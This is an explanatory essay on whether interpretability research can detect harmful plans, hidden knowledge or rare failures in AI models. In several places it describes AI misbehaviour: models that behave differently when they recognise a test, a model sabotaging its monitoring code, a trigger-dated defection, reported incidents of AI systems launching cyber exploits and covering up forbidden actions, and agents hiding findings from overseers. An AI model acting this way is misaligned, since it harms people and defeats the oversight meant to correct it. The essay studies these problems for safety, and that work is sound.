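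The sample of about 20 million tokens contained too little text about the Golden Gate Bridge to measure the bridge feature. Instructions for making a biological weapon are surely much rarer than mentions of the bridge. Researchers could collect such instructions deliberately, but the collection might not cover every form the knowledge can take.

In the same collection, Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, compares the features that dictionaries miss to dark matter. Claude knew about things as obscure as small coffee shops in San Francisco, which suggests that it had at least a hundred times as many features as researchers had found. Olah thinks that, without a breakthrough, it may be effectively impossible to find features rarer than some threshold.

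Olah also considers rare features less important because they seldom come up. That is reasonable for explaining ordinary text, but it doesn't help with weapons, because a laboratory protocol that appears in only a few documents could still do great harm.

### Why a clean search proves little

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, is optimistic about using it to "demonstrate misalignment", meaning to show that a model has harmful aims. But in a passage that Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes, Nanda adds that "failure to do so tells us little". A calculation shows why. Suppose that researchers think there is a 10% chance that a model has a harmful plan. Their search would find such a plan 30% of the time, and it would raise a false alarm for 1% of models without one. If the search finds something, the chance that the model has a plan becomes

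(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 77%

If it finds nothing, the chance is still

(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 7%

A positive result greatly raises the estimated chance of a harmful plan, while a negative result lowers it only from 10% to 7%. If the search could find 99% of harmful plans, a negative result would lower the chance to about 0.1%. The value of a negative result therefore depends almost entirely on the share of harmful plans the search can find, which nobody knows.

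Researchers can estimate how often they would detect a problem in a model by planting one and asking other people to find it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described one such exercise in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). One team gave a model a flaw, and several other teams tried to identify it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. But the teams knew there was a flaw, and a planted flaw may be easier to detect than one that develops over the whole of training.

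A search of a model's activations can also miss a plan that isn't represented in them at the time. A model that would misbehave only in certain circumstances might represent nothing unusual until those circumstances arise, even though its weights already determine what it will do.

### The goals of 2024 and 2025

Olah wrote in July 2024 that researchers had made significant progress on superposition, and listed five further hurdles on the way to understanding a whole network. Progress on them since then has been uneven:

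- Dictionaries miss many features. They have grown, but nobody has shown that one is close to complete.
- A feature can be spread over several layers. Cross-layer transcoders deal with this directly, although they can give a misleading account of the steps.
- Attention heads may also mix several functions together. Researchers can now trace some attention patterns to pairs of features, but they still can't explain attention in general.
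- Some weights connect features only because their directions overlap. Anthropic's researchers have begun to measure these connections in small models.
- Even a correct list of parts wouldn't explain the whole. An attribution graph covers one output word on one prompt, and this hurdle has probably seen the least progress.

Olah was optimistic, partly because researchers could work on these problems in parallel. That has proved right, since researchers have worked on each of them. But the last problem may depend on the others, because a summary of a network would have the same gaps as the parts it was built from.

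Amodei set 2027 as the deadline for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models. With 2027 weeks away, companies have probes that can detect particular kinds of misuse, and NLAs have helped explain some unexpected behavior. These advances don't establish that the tools catch most problems, because nobody has a complete list of problems to compare with the ones they catch.

Recent events suggest that the aim is still some way off. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Claude and other AI systems had directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and had tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Anthropic's interpretability team has put a lot of work into investigating such behavior. This work may well prevent some future incidents, but if the team could reliably detect these problems, it would have caught most of them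 earlier.

### Practical tasks or full understanding

In 2025, Google DeepMind's team gave up on near-complete understanding as its main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published that December, announced that the team was turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. The team measures progress with proxy tasks, which are tasks on today's models that stand in for a later and more important goal. For example, detecting requests for cyberattacks could be practice for detecting sabotage by a more capable model.

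The team's disappointing results with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) help explain the change. Simple probes were better than SAEs at recognizing harmful requests, but researchers who judged SAE features only by how meaningful they looked could have missed this for years.

Google DeepMind considers interpretability good at producing surprising insights but weak at being complete or precise, so it prefers questions that don't need a complete answer. For example, if a model inserted a security flaw into the code that monitors it, the team would investigate whether the model did this deliberately or out of confusion. That requires evidence about a single event, which is much easier to get than evidence that the model would never do such a thing.

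Because the proxy tasks come from today's models, a method could do well on all of them and still miss a problem that appears only in much more capable systems. Nanda seems to accept this. According to Henry, Nanda doesn't expect any current line of research to provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, but thinks that helping with the systems that come before it would be worth the investment.

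Anthropic, long the best-known advocate of full understanding, has moved in the same direction. Lindsey explains that the team's main aim was once to break models down into interpretable components and describe how these work together. Over the past year, it has turned toward research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It still does basic science, studying models at several levels of abstraction.

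The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, still wants a much fuller understanding of how models work. Its researchers are concerned with failures too rare to appear in tests. If 10,000 test conversations produce no failure, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 at the usual 95% confidence level, or 3,000 failures in 10 million conversations. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives an even harder case, a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. No number of ordinary tests would produce that failure.

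ARC hopes to calculate the failure rate from the model's mechanism. To see how that could work, suppose that a model fails only when two features are active together, and that each is active in one conversation in 10,000. If they are independent, the failure rate is

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 100 million

In this example, a model fails only when two features are active together, and always fails then. Each feature is active in about 1 in 10,000 conversations, so if the two are independent, the failure rate is about 1 in 100 million. A million test conversations would then probably include no failures, but they would include about 100 cases of each feature, enough to estimate roughly how often each is active. Estimating the failure rate also requires knowing how the features are related. If one is active in half of the conversations that activate the other, the failure rate is about 1 in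 20,000, which is 5,000 times as high as if they were independent.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) sets out the full plan. Researchers would record the structure that forms in a model during training, use it to improve an estimate of how often the model fails catastrophically, and then train the model to lower that estimate. The plan is still mostly a research program. Hilton's team tested ways to estimate the probability of rare outputs on transformers with one to four layers. Searching for inputs that made the output more likely worked better than extrapolating from activations, and both worked better than ordinary sampling.

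Researchers in these programs disagree more about what to do next than about what interpretability can do now. If ARC's method worked on large models, it would address whether a model has any dangerous behavior that researchers missed, a question Google's program deliberately avoids. But Google's program is more likely to produce something that companies can use on current models.

### Between 90% and 0.01%

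In October 2026, Cammarata reopened the debate over whether models can be fully understood. Cammarata called the outlook "far better than I'd feared", based on the case for neurons as readable units. Cammarata also reports similar results for Qwen3-32B and for models with up to trillions of weights, including Kimi K3.

Other researchers were less impressed. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems easier. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the picture much. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression.

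Hilton's figure of 0.01% can be compatible with an audit in which about 90% of neuron poles had one main job. The summary gives no unit for Hilton's figure, and the percentage can depend heavily on what is counted. Suppose researchers have good descriptions of 900,000 of a model's million neurons and have tested how 50 million pairs of neurons affect each other. A million neurons form about 500 billion pairs, so the researchers have described 90% of the neurons but tested only 0.01% of the pairs.

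These numbers are invented, and Hilton may have had another measure in mind. ARC's work suggests a demanding measure, since an explanation would have to be precise enough to calculate how often a model fails. A short description such as "the Titanic" would help very little with that calculation, but it could still be useful to someone who wants to know why a model mentioned a ship.

Neither percentage is therefore a good measure of how close researchers are to making models safe. Cammarata warns against relying on a single score. He told MIT Technology Review that the findings aren't a full solution and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. That question is central for biological weapons because a dangerous answer could combine many pieces of knowledge that are harmless by themselves.

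The optimistic view has also attracted business interest. In November 2026, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire, Cammarata's employer, about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. OpenAI's interest shows that it sees promise in the research, but doesn't help settle who is right.

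### What companies do before a release

Anthropic already uses interpretability to investigate models before release. In its audit of Claude Opus 4.6, NLAs helped researchers trace unexpected replies in foreign languages to faulty training examples. Such findings are useful because a company can then correct the data.

Interpretability can also help with a weakness in ordinary safety tests, which is that a model may behave well because it recognizes that it is being tested. Researchers can look for the direction that represents "this is a test", suppress it and see whether the model behaves worse. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cites Anthropic's work on this problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence on Google's change of course.

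Companies mostly justify their risk ratings with evidence other than what they find inside a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon. It also raises its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because of greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Those incidents were evidence from models' behavior, not from their activations.

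Anthropic released the model anyway, in two versions that differ in their safeguards. It did the same with the model's successor in November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organizations have to apply for access to Mythos. A company that could show that its model lacked dangerous knowledge wouldn't need this division. Interpretability seems to help Anthropic find and explain problems, but these release decisions don't appear to have depended on it.

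Google and OpenAI also rely heavily on reading text. Google DeepMind used language models to search transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro's training for strange behavior, and found unusual expressions of emotion and signs that the model had detected that it was being tested. OpenAI measures how well people or other models can find problems by reading a model's chain of thought. Lindsey notes that OpenAI reported GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor this way than GPT-5.6 Sol.

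Anthropic has found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As models do more of their thinking internally, their text will reveal less, so companies will need to rely more on reading activations. At present, they can often compare what they read in the activations with the text. For example, an NLA's description of a plan is more believable if the model also writes about the plan. That check will become less useful as models write out less of their reasoning, even though companies will need the descriptions more.

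### Whether AI agents could close the gap

Much of interpretability is repetitive work, which AI agents can do quickly. A person who spent one minute on each of the 30 million features in the transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku would need 500,000 hours, or about 250 working years. Agents could label all the features, design experiments for each one and repeat the process for every new model. Cammarata recommends running experiments "at agentic scale", and agents have already written descriptions of neurons for a related study at Goodfire.

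Google DeepMind wants to start automating the work now, in case AI also speeds up the development of more capable models. It also proposes agents that investigate behavior flagged by a monitor. Such an agent could change details of the situation, rerun the model and examine the model's activations to find out what caused the behavior. Using an agent on every conversation would cost too much, but each investigation would cost less than one done by a person.

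People could check much of the agents' work without repeating it. If an agent says a feature causes a model to mention anthrax, it can predict what will happen when researchers remove the feature, and they can then run the experiment to see whether it was right. With agents, testing claims about particular outputs, including claims about long chains of thought, could therefore take much less work.

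Agents would help less with showing that a model lacks a concept. If they labeled 30 million features and were right about 95% of them, 1.5 million labels would be wrong, and nobody would know in advance which ones. More importantly, the agents could label every feature correctly and still miss any concept for which the transcoder has no feature.

It may also be hard to trust what the agents report. If they are copies of the model they are studying, they may miss the same things it does, and a model with harmful aims might have a reason to hide what it found. Using agents from several companies would reduce these risks but not remove them, since models trained on similar text could make similar mistakes.

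Agents might help most by letting researchers measure how well the searches work. One group of agents could plant thousands of different problems in test models, and another could look for them without knowing what they were. Researchers would then learn which kinds of problem the tools find and which they miss, making it easier to interpret a search that finds nothing. They would still have to judge whether the planted problems were similar enough to those that arise on their own.
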